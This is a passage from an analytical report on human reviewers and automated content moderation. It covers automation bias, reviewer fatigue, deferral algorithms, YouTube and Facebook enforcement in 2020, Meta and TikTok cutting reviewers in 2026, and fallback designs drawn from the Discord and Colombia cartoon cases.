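The two findings may conflict less than they seem, because people can't directly see when a case is unlike the training data. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people without feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. A model can match reviewers' judgments on ordinary posts and still fail on new slang. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people's response to advice also depends on how confident they are in their own answer.

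The biography task fits this explanation. Short biographies gave participants little information, and they agreed with the model slightly more often on those than on long ones. For defendants' records, agreement fell by about ten percentage points on unfamiliar cases. People may rely on a model when unfamiliarity makes them less confident, and ignore it when they have their own view, right or wrong. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

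If reviewers defer to the software more when they are less confident in their own judgment, knowing the language and region helps them in two ways. A reviewer who speaks the dialect is more likely to recognize a new insult, and more likely to have the confidence to overrule the software when it gives that insult a low score.

### What to show a reviewer

Showing reviewers the model's score as well as its verdict may not alert them to doubtful cases. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) found that people disagreed with a model less when they could see the range of its plausible predictions, whether that range was wide or narrow, although a wide range should have invited more doubt. In *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju note that accuracy figures from one dataset become unreliable on unfamiliar data. A reviewer who has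 learned that the software is right 95% of the time may therefore trust it most when that figure no longer holds.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied cases that software hands to people because it is unsure. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of crowdworkers 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5% and the crowd's to 71.3%. Using the crowd's answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

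The researchers then gave new groups of raters different parts of the AI's output for the doubtful sentences. Raters who saw its verdict, reasoning and evidence were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, up from 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw the verdict with a confidence score also did significantly worse on the AI's mistakes.

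Raters' average accuracy rose significantly only when they saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. With this help, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Showing two opposing AI arguments, as in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right.

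For a moderator, the equivalent would be the conversation around a post, the account's history and recent uses of an unfamiliar word, with no score or suggested action. This extrapolates from fact-checking, and selected evidence can mislead too. For example, software that takes an insult literally may retrieve examples of the literal meaning.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the machine's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Still, a platform can't assume that an interface tested on new reviewers will suit experienced ones.

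### Hard cases, tiredness and distress

The drop from 80.6% to 71.3% shows that people often struggle with the same cases as software. A reviewer's accuracy on an ordinary mix of posts is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on the posts software passes to them. With the costs used earlier, reviewers who never made mistakes were worth using for scores from 0.1 to 0.8. If reviewers misjudge 29% of the posts they receive, as the crowd did with the doubtful sentences, that range shrinks to about 0.28 to 0.40.

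Reviewers see little besides ambiguous content. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes YouTube and Spotify sending it to people while software sorts the clearer cases. Tonneau and colleagues found that 38% of the tweets ranked highest for hate were offensive but did not target a protected group, so a reviewer who started at the top would see many posts that only resembled hate speech.

Judging only such posts might also change a reviewer's standards. Someone who rarely sees ordinary insults may forget how mild most of them are, or may come to expect violations because so many posts in the queue are violations. These experiments didn't measure either effect.

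There is better evidence, mostly from medicine, that accuracy changes during a working day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy scans in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The same change among moderators would raise wrongful removals from about 173 to 283 for every 1,000 harmless posts reviewed. Late morning is not the end of a long shift, however, so tiredness may not be the only cause.

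The decline appears milder in simple online work. Mou and colleagues examined 2,571 crowdworkers who had each labelled 200 small pictures. Only 18 of them (0.7%) lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first half and the second, and nine of those had passed the checks meant to catch inattentive workers. Other people labelled the same pictures accurately, so harder pictures weren't the reason. The researchers also cite studies of abusive language which found that one person's judgments can shift between sessions, making labels less consistent but not necessarily worse over time.

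The effect of distressing material is harder to predict. A reviewer who has watched violent footage all day might remove borderline posts to be safe, or might stop finding them shocking and leave them up. Either change would move precision and recall in opposite directions, but a reviewer who rushed to get a video off the screen could make both worse. *HateBuffer* proposes softening hateful text before moderators read it, to protect their mental well-being, but this could remove the word or tone that decides the case.

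Loss of skill is plausible for a similar reason. If practice raised raters' accuracy by more than seven points, people who rarely make decisions may lose some of that gain. But Jain and colleagues measured only improvement with practice, and no one in their study returned after a six-month break, so we can't tell from it how quickly a moderator's judgment fades. Knowledge of the rules and current slang probably goes out of date faster than general judgment, because rules and slang change while the reviewer is doing other work.

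### Software that tracks a reviewer's accuracy

Mou and colleagues' *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* applies the earlier deferral rule, without the cost of a review, to a reviewer whose accuracy changes. If a reviewer starts the day more accurate than the software but ends it less accurate, the software should send them a post in the morning but handle the same post itself in the afternoon.

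The system can't observe α, so it has to estimate it. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence, receives each post's content and whether the reviewer was right the last time the system could check. It then scores each possible label and the option of deferring to the reviewer. If deferral scores highest, the system sends the post to the reviewer.

For the moderation test, the researchers divided 24,783 tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, into sequences of ten. One simulated reviewer was right about every tweet at the start of a sequence and 55% of those at the end. Of two other simulated reviewers, one improved briefly before tiring and the other improved throughout. The software alone was right about 88% of the time.

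| Simulated reviewer | Accuracy with standard deferral | Accuracy with tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 90.70% | 92.05% |
| Improvement, then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.48% |
| Improvement with practice | 93.03% | 93.90% |

For the declining reviewer, tracking removed about one error in seven. But at 30 seconds a tweet, this reviewer goes from perfect to barely better than chance in five minutes, much faster than any decline in the studies of real people. The simulated mistakes were also random, so a fresh reviewer was as good on an obscure insult as on an obvious one, whereas real reviewers make more mistakes on difficult posts, which are the ones they receive.

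The decline also followed the same timetable in training and testing, so the software could learn when to expect it. In a similar test with pictures, the system kept most of its advantage even when it received no information about whether the person had been right. When the researchers replayed real answers from three picture labellers, tracking improved results by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could have been chance. These results are encouraging, but Mou and colleagues say they haven't validated the method with real moderators.

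A more basic problem for this use is that the method assumes the task stays the same. During a crisis, reviewers tire from long shifts while the software receives posts of kinds it wasn't trained on. If the system detects only the reviewers' decline, it will give more decisions to software whose accuracy may have fallen further than theirs. A platform would need fresh labels to track the accuracy of both. The researchers also warn that records of a person's accuracy could be used to monitor workers, and that a system that rarely sends someone cases can't detect when their accuracy has recovered.

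### Deciding first, and deciding twice

The most direct protection against automation bias is having reviewers record a decision before they see the software's answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. It can't remove the software's influence entirely, because a post's presence in the queue already hints that it breaks a rule. In Facebook's review system, for example, each case arrives with a suspected violation. Mixing ordinary posts into the queue weakens the hint, and hiding the suspected violation until the reviewer has decided weakens it further.

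A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose reviewers each misjudge 10% of posts, independently of one another, and a third decides when the first two disagree. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, but each post takes 2.18 reviews on average, so a team that could handle 10,000 cases a day with single review could handle only about 4,600. That may be worth it for account suspensions or threats of violence, but during a surge the team won't have the capacity to do it for most other cases.

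In practice, people often make the same mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round, and a majority of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Reviewers with different backgrounds or knowledge of different dialects might share fewer mistakes than reviewers trained together.

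The overlap is much worse if everyone sees the same bad suggestion. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, 54% of people with a wrong single suggestion chose the wrong law. If everyone who chose wrongly had picked the suggested law, a majority vote of three such people would have been wrong about 56% of the time, slightly worse than one person. They would also often have agreed with each other, so a manager who measured quality by how often reviewers agreed would have found little to worry about. The second reviewer therefore needs to work without seeing the software's verdict or the first reviewer's.

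### Test cases and practice

A platform can measure reviewers' accuracy by adding unmarked test posts with known answers to their queues. About 69 test posts give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A reviewer who handles 960 posts in an eight-hour day would see that many in about seven days if test posts made up 1% of the queue, or in a day and a half if they made up 5%. This is too slow to show whether one reviewer is tired on a particular afternoon, but pooled results from 50 reviewers could show within a day whether the team's accuracy falls towards the end of a shift.

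Some test posts should carry a deliberately wrong suggestion. If reviewers catch 90% of violations when they see no suggestion but only 60% when the software suggests "harmless", the difference measures automation bias. The posts come from closed cases, so test mistakes don't affect users. Test posts also become outdated, like the fixed sets that engineers use to check models. Reviewers can score well on last year's slang and miss this month's, so specialists need to keep adding recent cases.

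Regularly reviewing ordinary posts is the simplest way to limit any loss of skill. The platform needs reviewers to check a random sample for new abuse anyway, and this also gives them practice at recognizing harmless posts. But in the baseline example, a sample of 1,000 posts contains only about two violations, so a training queue needs extra ones. For a team of 200 people who now mostly do other jobs, half an hour of review each would take 100 staff hours a day and give each person about 60 decisions. No experiment here shows whether 60 is enough, but the test posts among them would show whose accuracy was slipping.

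## What happened when platforms ran with fewer reviewers

Test posts and practice sessions only help a platform that still has reviewers. In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic sent most reviewers home, and YouTube and Facebook had to rely much more on software. In 2026, Meta and TikTok are cutting reviewers on purpose. The software is far better now, so the error rates from 2020 don't apply today, but the 2020 shortage is better documented.

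### YouTube removes more, 2020

Reviewers normally clear millions of software-flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When reviewers went home during the pandemic, the company chose to let the software remove more videos without review, knowing that some would be harmless. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations up.

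From April to June, YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos, its highest quarterly total up to then. The company said this was more than double the previous quarter's total. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million for the earlier quarter, which is consistent with that. But Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) and WARC (2020) both cite 6.1 million from YouTube's own enforcement report, which makes the increase 87%.

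Both comparisons exaggerate the change, because the 6.1 million was about two million below normal, according to WARC. YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos in the same quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), so the increase over a year was only 27%.

Removals under some policies changed much more than total removals. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. YouTube had deliberately accepted lower accuracy for extremism and child safety, even though this meant removing innocent videos of dares and challenges. Child safety overtook spam as the most common reason for removal, accounting for a third of the total (MyJoyOnline, 2020).

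| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos restored on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Overturn rate | 25% | About 50% |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Restored videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

If the reviewers who restored those 161,000 videos were right, at least 1.4% of removals were mistakes. The true share was probably much higher, because hardly anyone appealed. If 30% of the people whose videos YouTube wrongly removed appealed, about 5% of removals were mistakes, and if only 10% appealed, the share was 14%. The 50% overturn rate on appeals almost certainly overstates the share of mistakes among all removals, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal.

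Many people had little to gain from appealing. Three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer. YouTube also withheld strikes for videos it removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. This protected channels from strikes caused by the software's mistakes, but gave their owners less reason to appeal.

People appealed nearly the same share of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the later one. If people were as willing as before to challenge a wrongful removal, the share of removals that were wrong roughly doubled. Each quarter's appeals don't exactly match its removals, because some people appeal in the following quarter.

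Removing more videos probably stopped many real violations. YouTube removed 5.3 million more videos than in the previous quarter and restored 120,000 more. If one in ten wrongful removals led to an appeal, about 1.2 million of the additional removals were mistakes and 4.1 million were correct. If only one in 20 did, 2.4 million were mistakes, or nearly half of the additional removals. YouTube could have narrowed this range by having people check a random sample of the removals.

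YouTube kept people in charge of appeals. Google's *Transparency Report* states that appeals against removals go to human review, and YouTube assigned extra staff to them in 2020. Checking 325,439 appeals takes far less work than checking millions of flagged videos, but relying on appeals leaves users to find the mistakes.

### Facebook finds less, 2020

Facebook also relied more on software, but in some categories it took action on far fewer posts. The table's figures for the first two quarters come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), and those for the third come from Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

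| Posts acted on | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,400 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
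| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

On Instagram, action against suicide and self-injury content fell by 79%, and action against child exploitation fell by about half. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), a reporter asks why the worst content needed human reviewers when software was finding so much hate speech. Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, answers that graphic content is very hard to review at home with family around. Facebook had begun bringing a small number of reviewers back to its offices to do this work.

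Losing those reviewers also made the software less useful. Rosen (2020) explains in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that people help improve the technology that finds identical and nearly identical copies of this content. Suppose each new image a reviewer confirms lets the software remove 20 copies. If reviewers confirm 1,000 fewer images, the platform removes 21,000 fewer posts, counting the 1,000 originals and their 20,000 copies.

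By August, most reviewers were working again, mainly from home. In the third quarter, both Instagram figures returned to about their first-quarter levels. Enforcement fell when reviewers left and recovered as they came back, so their absence is a convincing explanation for the drop, although Facebook also improved its software during those months.

The shortage of reviewers explains the decline less well for suicide and self-injury content on Facebook itself. The company acted on 5 million posts in the last quarter of 2019 (Gizmodo, 2020), 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Most of the decline came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March, so it must have had another cause.

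Facebook took action on 41% less violent and graphic content, a drop that Rosen's summary doesn't mention. People may have posted less of it, or Facebook may have missed more. Prevalence data would have helped show which, but with fewer reviewers, Facebook gave priority to removing harmful posts and didn't measure prevalence for this category that quarter.

With fewer reviewers, Facebook acted on more posts where its software could work alone and on fewer where it depended on people. It more than doubled its action against hate speech, an increase Rosen attributes to better detection in English and more automation in languages including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. Tubefilter therefore oversimplifies when it contrasts YouTube's over-enforcement with Facebook's apparent preference for removing less.

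Nobody outside Facebook can tell how many of those 22.5 million hate-speech decisions were mistakes. The company often couldn't offer appeals, but users could still register their disagreement, and staff looked for patterns in these responses and restored some posts. YouTube's overturn rate showed that its mistakes had become more common, but Facebook's figures for the same months can't be used to check this.

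### Which mistake to prefer

When reviewers are missing, a platform has to decide what to do with the posts they would have judged. Suppose they normally check 10,000 borderline posts a day, of which 3,000 break the rules. Removing them all causes 7,000 wrongful removals, while leaving them all up causes 3,000 missed violations. With the earlier weights of 5 for a wrongful removal and 10 for a missed violation, the total loss is 35,000 for removing the posts and 30,000 for leaving them up.

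The answer depends on the type of content. If a missed violation does 100 units of harm, as in the earlier example of violent threats, leaving the posts up does 300,000 units. YouTube's decision to accept more mistaken removals on extremism and child safety than on other policies follows this reasoning.

If a platform's scores are still reliable, it can use them to decide which of the 10,000 posts to remove. It should remove any post whose chance of breaking the rules is above one in three at the first pair of costs, or above about 5% at the second.

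Wrongful removals are also easier to notice and undo than missed violations. YouTube could restore a video and leave the channel's record clean, though a video about that day's news may have lost its audience by then. Facebook had no equivalent remedy if it missed a post encouraging suicide, and it might never know about the post unless somebody reported it. A platform that removes too much will therefore tend to look worse in its own statistics than one that removes too little.

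### Meta replaces reviewers, 2026

Meta's current reduction in reviewers was planned rather than forced by an emergency. In March, Meta (2026) said that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, which employ many of its reviewers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these vendors. Meta didn't say how many of its thousands of contractors would lose their work, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

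Meta considers software better suited than people to repetitive reviews of graphic content, and to areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing tactics. Facebook struggled to get graphic content reviewed in 2020. Software that can do this well would spare people a lot of distress and keep working if offices closed. But somebody has to keep checking whether it recognizes offenders' new tactics.

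Meta deploys a new system only after comparing its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and finding that it consistently does better than existing methods. It then monitors the system's accuracy. Platforms had no time for this in March 2020. In early tests, Meta's new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also cut user reports about impersonation of the most frequently impersonated celebrities by over 80%, and views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. These figures don't include the harmless accounts or ads that the systems blocked by mistake.

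The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta says the new systems can adapt to regional slang and code words and add capacity in any language as needed. This would be a major improvement for languages that had few reviewers or none. But the announcement contains no accuracy figure for any individual language.

By June, language models had already replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Wallace. Meta's goal was for them to handle at least 90% of requests for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026. Most posts never reach a reviewer, so half of review requests is a much smaller share of all moderation decisions. If a category reached 90%, people would handle one-tenth of its requests, and returning to full human review would take about ten times as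 many reviewers.

*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026) reports that sources told a newspaper the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denies that saving money is the reason and says the models are better. It had already claimed in 2025 that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WYSU (2025).

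During the transition, Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation. Test results for one model don't automatically apply to the other.

### TikTok's cuts

*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. The rest could amount to 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day. The 97% figure also leaves out videos that reviewers checked and allowed, so it is a poor measure of how much TikTok needs reviewers. Lynda Ouazar, a former moderator, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses.

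TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In July 2026, it cut its trust and safety staff for the second year in a row, in layoffs that included about 300 jobs in Dublin. It also decided to close its Nashville office in October, cutting 250 jobs, including moderation jobs (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*).

AI isn't the only reason for these losses. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TikTok said it was centralizing some staff in "key operating hubs" and did not attribute the July cuts to automated moderation. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs at both companies in Ireland and Spain, with some of the work moving elsewhere. A hub may have enough reviewers in total but too few who know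 a particular dialect or follow a country's politics. The job figures don't show whether this has happened, or whether TikTok's decisions have become less accurate.

### Can the software improve while moderation gets worse?

Meta mainly claims that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average than people "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. The 13% figure probably refers to wrongful removals. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. The software would remove 990 correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. This is a useful improvement, and a plausible one given how much language models have advanced. Meta's published precision for Instagram has also risen since 2025.

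An average can improve while results for a smaller group get much worse. In an invented example, moderation software makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in one language.

| | Decisions | Reviewers' mistakes | Software's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 9,500 | 950 (10%) | 770 (8.1%) |
| One smaller language | 500 | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 870 (8.7%) |

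The same can happen with a rare kind of violation or a week of unusual news, because a test using old cases will contain few examples of either.

In November, some Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the company's AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes their accounts, which also describe "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Earlier in the year, employees had complained to the *Financial Times* about the speed of the change, the lack of oversight and poor measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

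These employees see the cases that go wrong, and some may fear for their own jobs. They can't tell from those cases how often the software makes mistakes overall, and the published accounts don't include error rates for any language. Meta could test their claim with about 69 posts in each language, which would probably be enough to reveal a doubling of mistakes like the one in the table. But it would need reviewers who know each language well enough to label the posts.

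Employees also say that wrongly moderated users now have a harder time getting mistakes corrected, which Meta's accuracy tests don't measure. The claims of better software and worse moderation can therefore both be true. For example, if the software makes 13% fewer wrongful removals but each one lasts three days instead of two, the total time that harmless posts are missing rises by about 30%.

User complaints are also incomplete evidence. Those that drew attention during this autumn's elections came from a president and a national protest movement rather than ordinary users. Users also complain more often about wrongful removals than about missed violations. There are exceptions, such as the AI-generated videos of child abuse that Harrison Dupré says stayed up after users reported them. But a few cases can't show whether reviewers would have missed fewer violations.

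Independent evidence is scarce. According to Wallace, an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, found that platforms had disclosed little about how they test their automated systems. The institute called relying mainly on such systems during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition". Given Meta's figures, a general collapse in accuracy is unlikely, but there could still have been serious failures in particular languages or during unusual events.

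Comparing software with people also leaves out the option of using both. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, giving people the doubtful cases worked better than using the AI alone, even though the AI was more accurate than people overall. Even if Meta is right that its models outperform its reviewers, it could still lose accuracy by replacing too many reviewers.

Appeals may also become less useful as a check on automated moderation. People judged YouTube's appeals in 2020, but Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions, according to heise. If similar models now also judge appeals, the overturn rate may fall only because the models repeat their mistakes.

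## How to design the human fallback

YouTube and Facebook had to improvise when their reviewers went home in March 2020. A platform that plans its fallback can decide, while its software still works, who may overrule the software, what happens to posts in the meantime, and when automatic decisions may start again.

### From the first alarm to normal service

In the earlier earthquake example, precision fell from 90% to 64% because harmless news footage resembled forbidden violence. Before such an emergency, somebody has to write down what will trigger the platform's response. Suppose reviewers check 30 removals every morning, which takes 15 minutes, and raise the alarm if they find at least seven mistakes. At 90% precision, they raise a false alarm about once every 39 days. At 64%, they have a 95% chance of catching the problem on the first morning. The event itself can also be a trigger,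 since an earthquake can be expected to bring unusual footage before anyone checks a sample.

The alarm should go to one named person on duty who has a deputy and can change the settings without calling a meeting. If it goes to a whole team, everyone may assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

That person chooses a temporary measure, such as stopping the automatic removal of violent footage while leaving other policies alone. The measure needs an end date, after which it expires unless someone justifies renewing it. Meta meant its lower thresholds for Israel and Gaza to be temporary, but they were still in place 65 days after the attack.

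Reviewers who know the language and the region judge the affected posts, preferably without seeing the software's verdict. They restore the harmless posts and confirm the other removals. Someone then looks for similar cases, because if the software wrongly removed one clip of a collapsing building, it has probably removed copies too, including some whose owners never appealed. The platform should restore them all and withdraw any strikes.

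Before automatic removal resumes, the software should pass a test on recent posts. Engineers can let it score posts without acting on them, while reviewers label a sample of those it would have removed. This test should assume that the software is still broken unless reviewers find few mistakes, whereas the morning check assumes that it works unless they find many. With 83 labelled posts and a limit of ten mistakes, software with 80% precision would pass less than 5% of the time, and software with 90% precision would pass about 80% of the time. The labelling takes about 40 minutes. Reviewers also need to sample the posts that the software would have left up, because software that removed hardly anything could pass a test of precision alone.

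### Choosing a temporary measure

The person in charge has several measures to choose from, and some mistakes are much easier to undo than others.

| Measure | Harm if it is the wrong choice | How easily the platform can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the removal threshold | More harmless posts disappear, and reviewers stop seeing them | The setting takes minutes to change back, but someone has to find and recheck the removed posts |
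| Raise the removal threshold | More violations stay up | The platform can remove them later, but people have already seen them |
| Limit the reach of doubtful posts | Harmless posts lose part of their audience, often without their owners knowing | Easily, though news may be out of date by then |
| Hold doubtful posts until someone reviews them | Harmless posts lose their whole audience during the wait | Easily if the queue is short |
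| Suspend automatic action in one category | Violations in that category stay up until a person acts | Easily, because the software can scan the same posts again later |

Limiting reach looks like a compromise between leaving a post up and hiding it. Let q be the share of its normal audience that a post keeps while it waits for review. As before, p is the chance that the post breaks the rules, M the cost of a missed violation and W the cost of a wrongful removal. If the harm is proportional to the audience gained or lost, the expected loss is

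qpM + (1 − q)(1 − p)W

For any given p, the expected loss is linear in q, so either full visibility or none is always at least as good as anything in between. A platform that trusts its scores should therefore choose whichever extreme has the lower expected loss. But platforms need a fallback when they can't trust their scores. With M = 10 and W = 5, as before, leaving the posts up causes a loss of 10 per post if they all break the rules, and hiding them causes a loss of 5 per post if they are all harmless. If the platform sets q to W/(M + W), or one-third, the expected loss is 3.33 per post whatever p is. Limiting reach is therefore useful mainly when the platform doesn't know p.

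The assumption about audiences isn't true of every post. A call to attack a particular person can cause harm even if only one person reads it, so the platform should hold it. A message telling relatives that someone is alive needs to reach them immediately, even though they are only a few people.

Suspending automatic action in one category can take little staff time. Suppose the software flags 1,070 posts a day as forbidden violence after the earthquake, and 800 of them are harmless. One person can review them all in about nine hours while the software keeps handling spam and nudity. A few reviewers couldn't keep up with a surge like the one in October 2023, so the platform would also have to limit posts' reach.

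When accuracy is in doubt, platforms should first suspend the automatic actions that do lasting damage, such as permanent bans. YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2023 followed a similar principle when they withheld strikes for some automatic removals.

### Discord: when a reviewer's decision has no effect

On paper, the chat platform Discord had a good fallback for uncertain matches. Its software compares uploads with known harmful material, and an employee reviews each match before the company acts. During the review, the software is supposed to pause the user's uploads. The pause is a minor inconvenience for an innocent user and ends when the reviewer clears the account.

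A bug at Discord banned users and kept the bans in place even after reviewers had looked at the images and cleared the accounts, according to the company's explanation, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). The bug affected about 8,200 accounts from May 2026 until early July. Another 200 followed in a single weekend, when the software flagged images with grids, such as chessboards and inventories from the game Minecraft.

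The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) reports that Discord acknowledged the problem on July 7, after a week of public complaints. The company said it had unbanned everyone affected, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that X users attached a note to Discord's post disputing this.

Similarity matching always produces some false matches, and Discord had planned for them. By its account, the reviewers also did their job. The software that should have carried out their decisions failed, so more or better reviewers would not have lifted any bans. Better matching would have reduced the number of wrongful bans, but reviewers still could not have lifted the rest.

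The bug banned roughly 130 to 240 accounts a day, depending on when in May it began. In total, it banned about 0.004% of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, too few to affect an overall measure of accuracy. A much simpler check would have found it. Software could count, every hour, the accounts that a reviewer has cleared but that are still banned. That count should be zero, so even one account is enough to justify an alarm.

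Engineers can also rehearse the whole sequence by using a test account to upload a harmless image that they know will match. They then confirm that uploads pause, the case reaches a reviewer, and uploads resume when the reviewer clears it. Repeating this after every software update would catch a bug that turned pauses into bans.

A time limit gives further protection. If a restriction has lasted a day without a confirmed violation, it can end automatically or, for the most serious categories, trigger an alert to a senior reviewer. The timer has to run on software separate from the component that may fail, or the same fault could keep the restriction in place past the limit.

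### Colombia: when a successful appeal corrects only one post

A reviewer's decision can also take effect without fixing the cause of the mistake. In September 2020, after a police killing led to widespread protests in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta's software removed the cartoon 16 months later because it matched an entry in a matching bank for criminal organizations.

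The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a reviewer's mistake led Meta's software to remove copies of a cartoon across the platform. The reviewer had added the cartoon to a bank of images for automatic removal, even though Meta's process required two reviewers to agree. Users appealed 215 of the removals, and 210 of the appeals (98%) succeeded. Meta rejected the appeal of the user whose case reached the Board, citing a different rule, on violence and incitement. It later admitted that both the removal and the rejection were wrong.

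The number of removals and successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineering team at around the time the software removed this user's post. When the Board brought Meta the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the cartoon's entry in the bank. Meta removed the cartoon from the bank, restored the remaining copies and reversed the strikes only after the Board raised the case.

So 210 appeals over the cartoon had succeeded, but each had restored only one post. A platform can also count successful appeals against the entry that caused the removals. Suppose it pauses an entry when at least eight of the first ten appeals succeed. If 98% of appeals against a mistaken entry succeed, the platform would pause it more than 99.9% of the time, after about ten appeals instead of 215. Even at the baseline example's 36% overturn rate, it would pause a correct entry only about 0.6% of the time.

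During the pause, new copies would go to a reviewer instead of being removed automatically. People who wanted to spread forbidden material couldn't easily abuse the rule by filing many appeals, because only successful appeals would count.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022), updated in 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that Meta already used for some banks. It pauses a group of matches after a small number of successful appeals, if the success rate is high enough. For some established banks, staff pull out entries with many appeals within 48 hours. Confirmed mistakes go into an "ignore" bank, which stops the software from removing the same image again. Meta said it expected more teams to adopt the circuit breaker. It also agreed to work towards time limits for every bank, but not the same limit for all.

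Meta refused to publish the rate of mistaken entries for each policy. It argued that a bank is only one part of a larger system, and that later steps may correct its mistakes. The cartoon case counts against this argument, because appeals corrected 210 removals while the bank kept causing new ones. Most people probably never appealed. If one in ten did, the single entry caused more than 2,000 wrongful removals. The Board knew the real number but couldn't publish it, because Meta objected that it didn't accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

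### What makes an appeal effective

An appeal against a ban matters more than an appeal over one post, because a banned user may lose their contacts, customers and years of posts. In June 2026, the Oversight Board published *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, its first decision on a permanent ban. Meta had banned an Instagram user who had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticized how Meta handles accounts in general.

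More than 750 people and groups sent comments that met the Board's terms. Most were users who thought their bans were wrong or didn't understand them. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation. Others had lost accounts that strangers had taken over. Many complained that they couldn't appeal, or that Meta rejected their appeals within moments, apparently without human review.

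These comments can't show how often wrongful bans happen, since people with a grievance are the most likely to write, and the Board calls the accounts anecdotal. But if Meta did reject an appeal within moments, a person is unlikely to have read it. Some comments may describe an older process, because Meta said in March 2026 that people would make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

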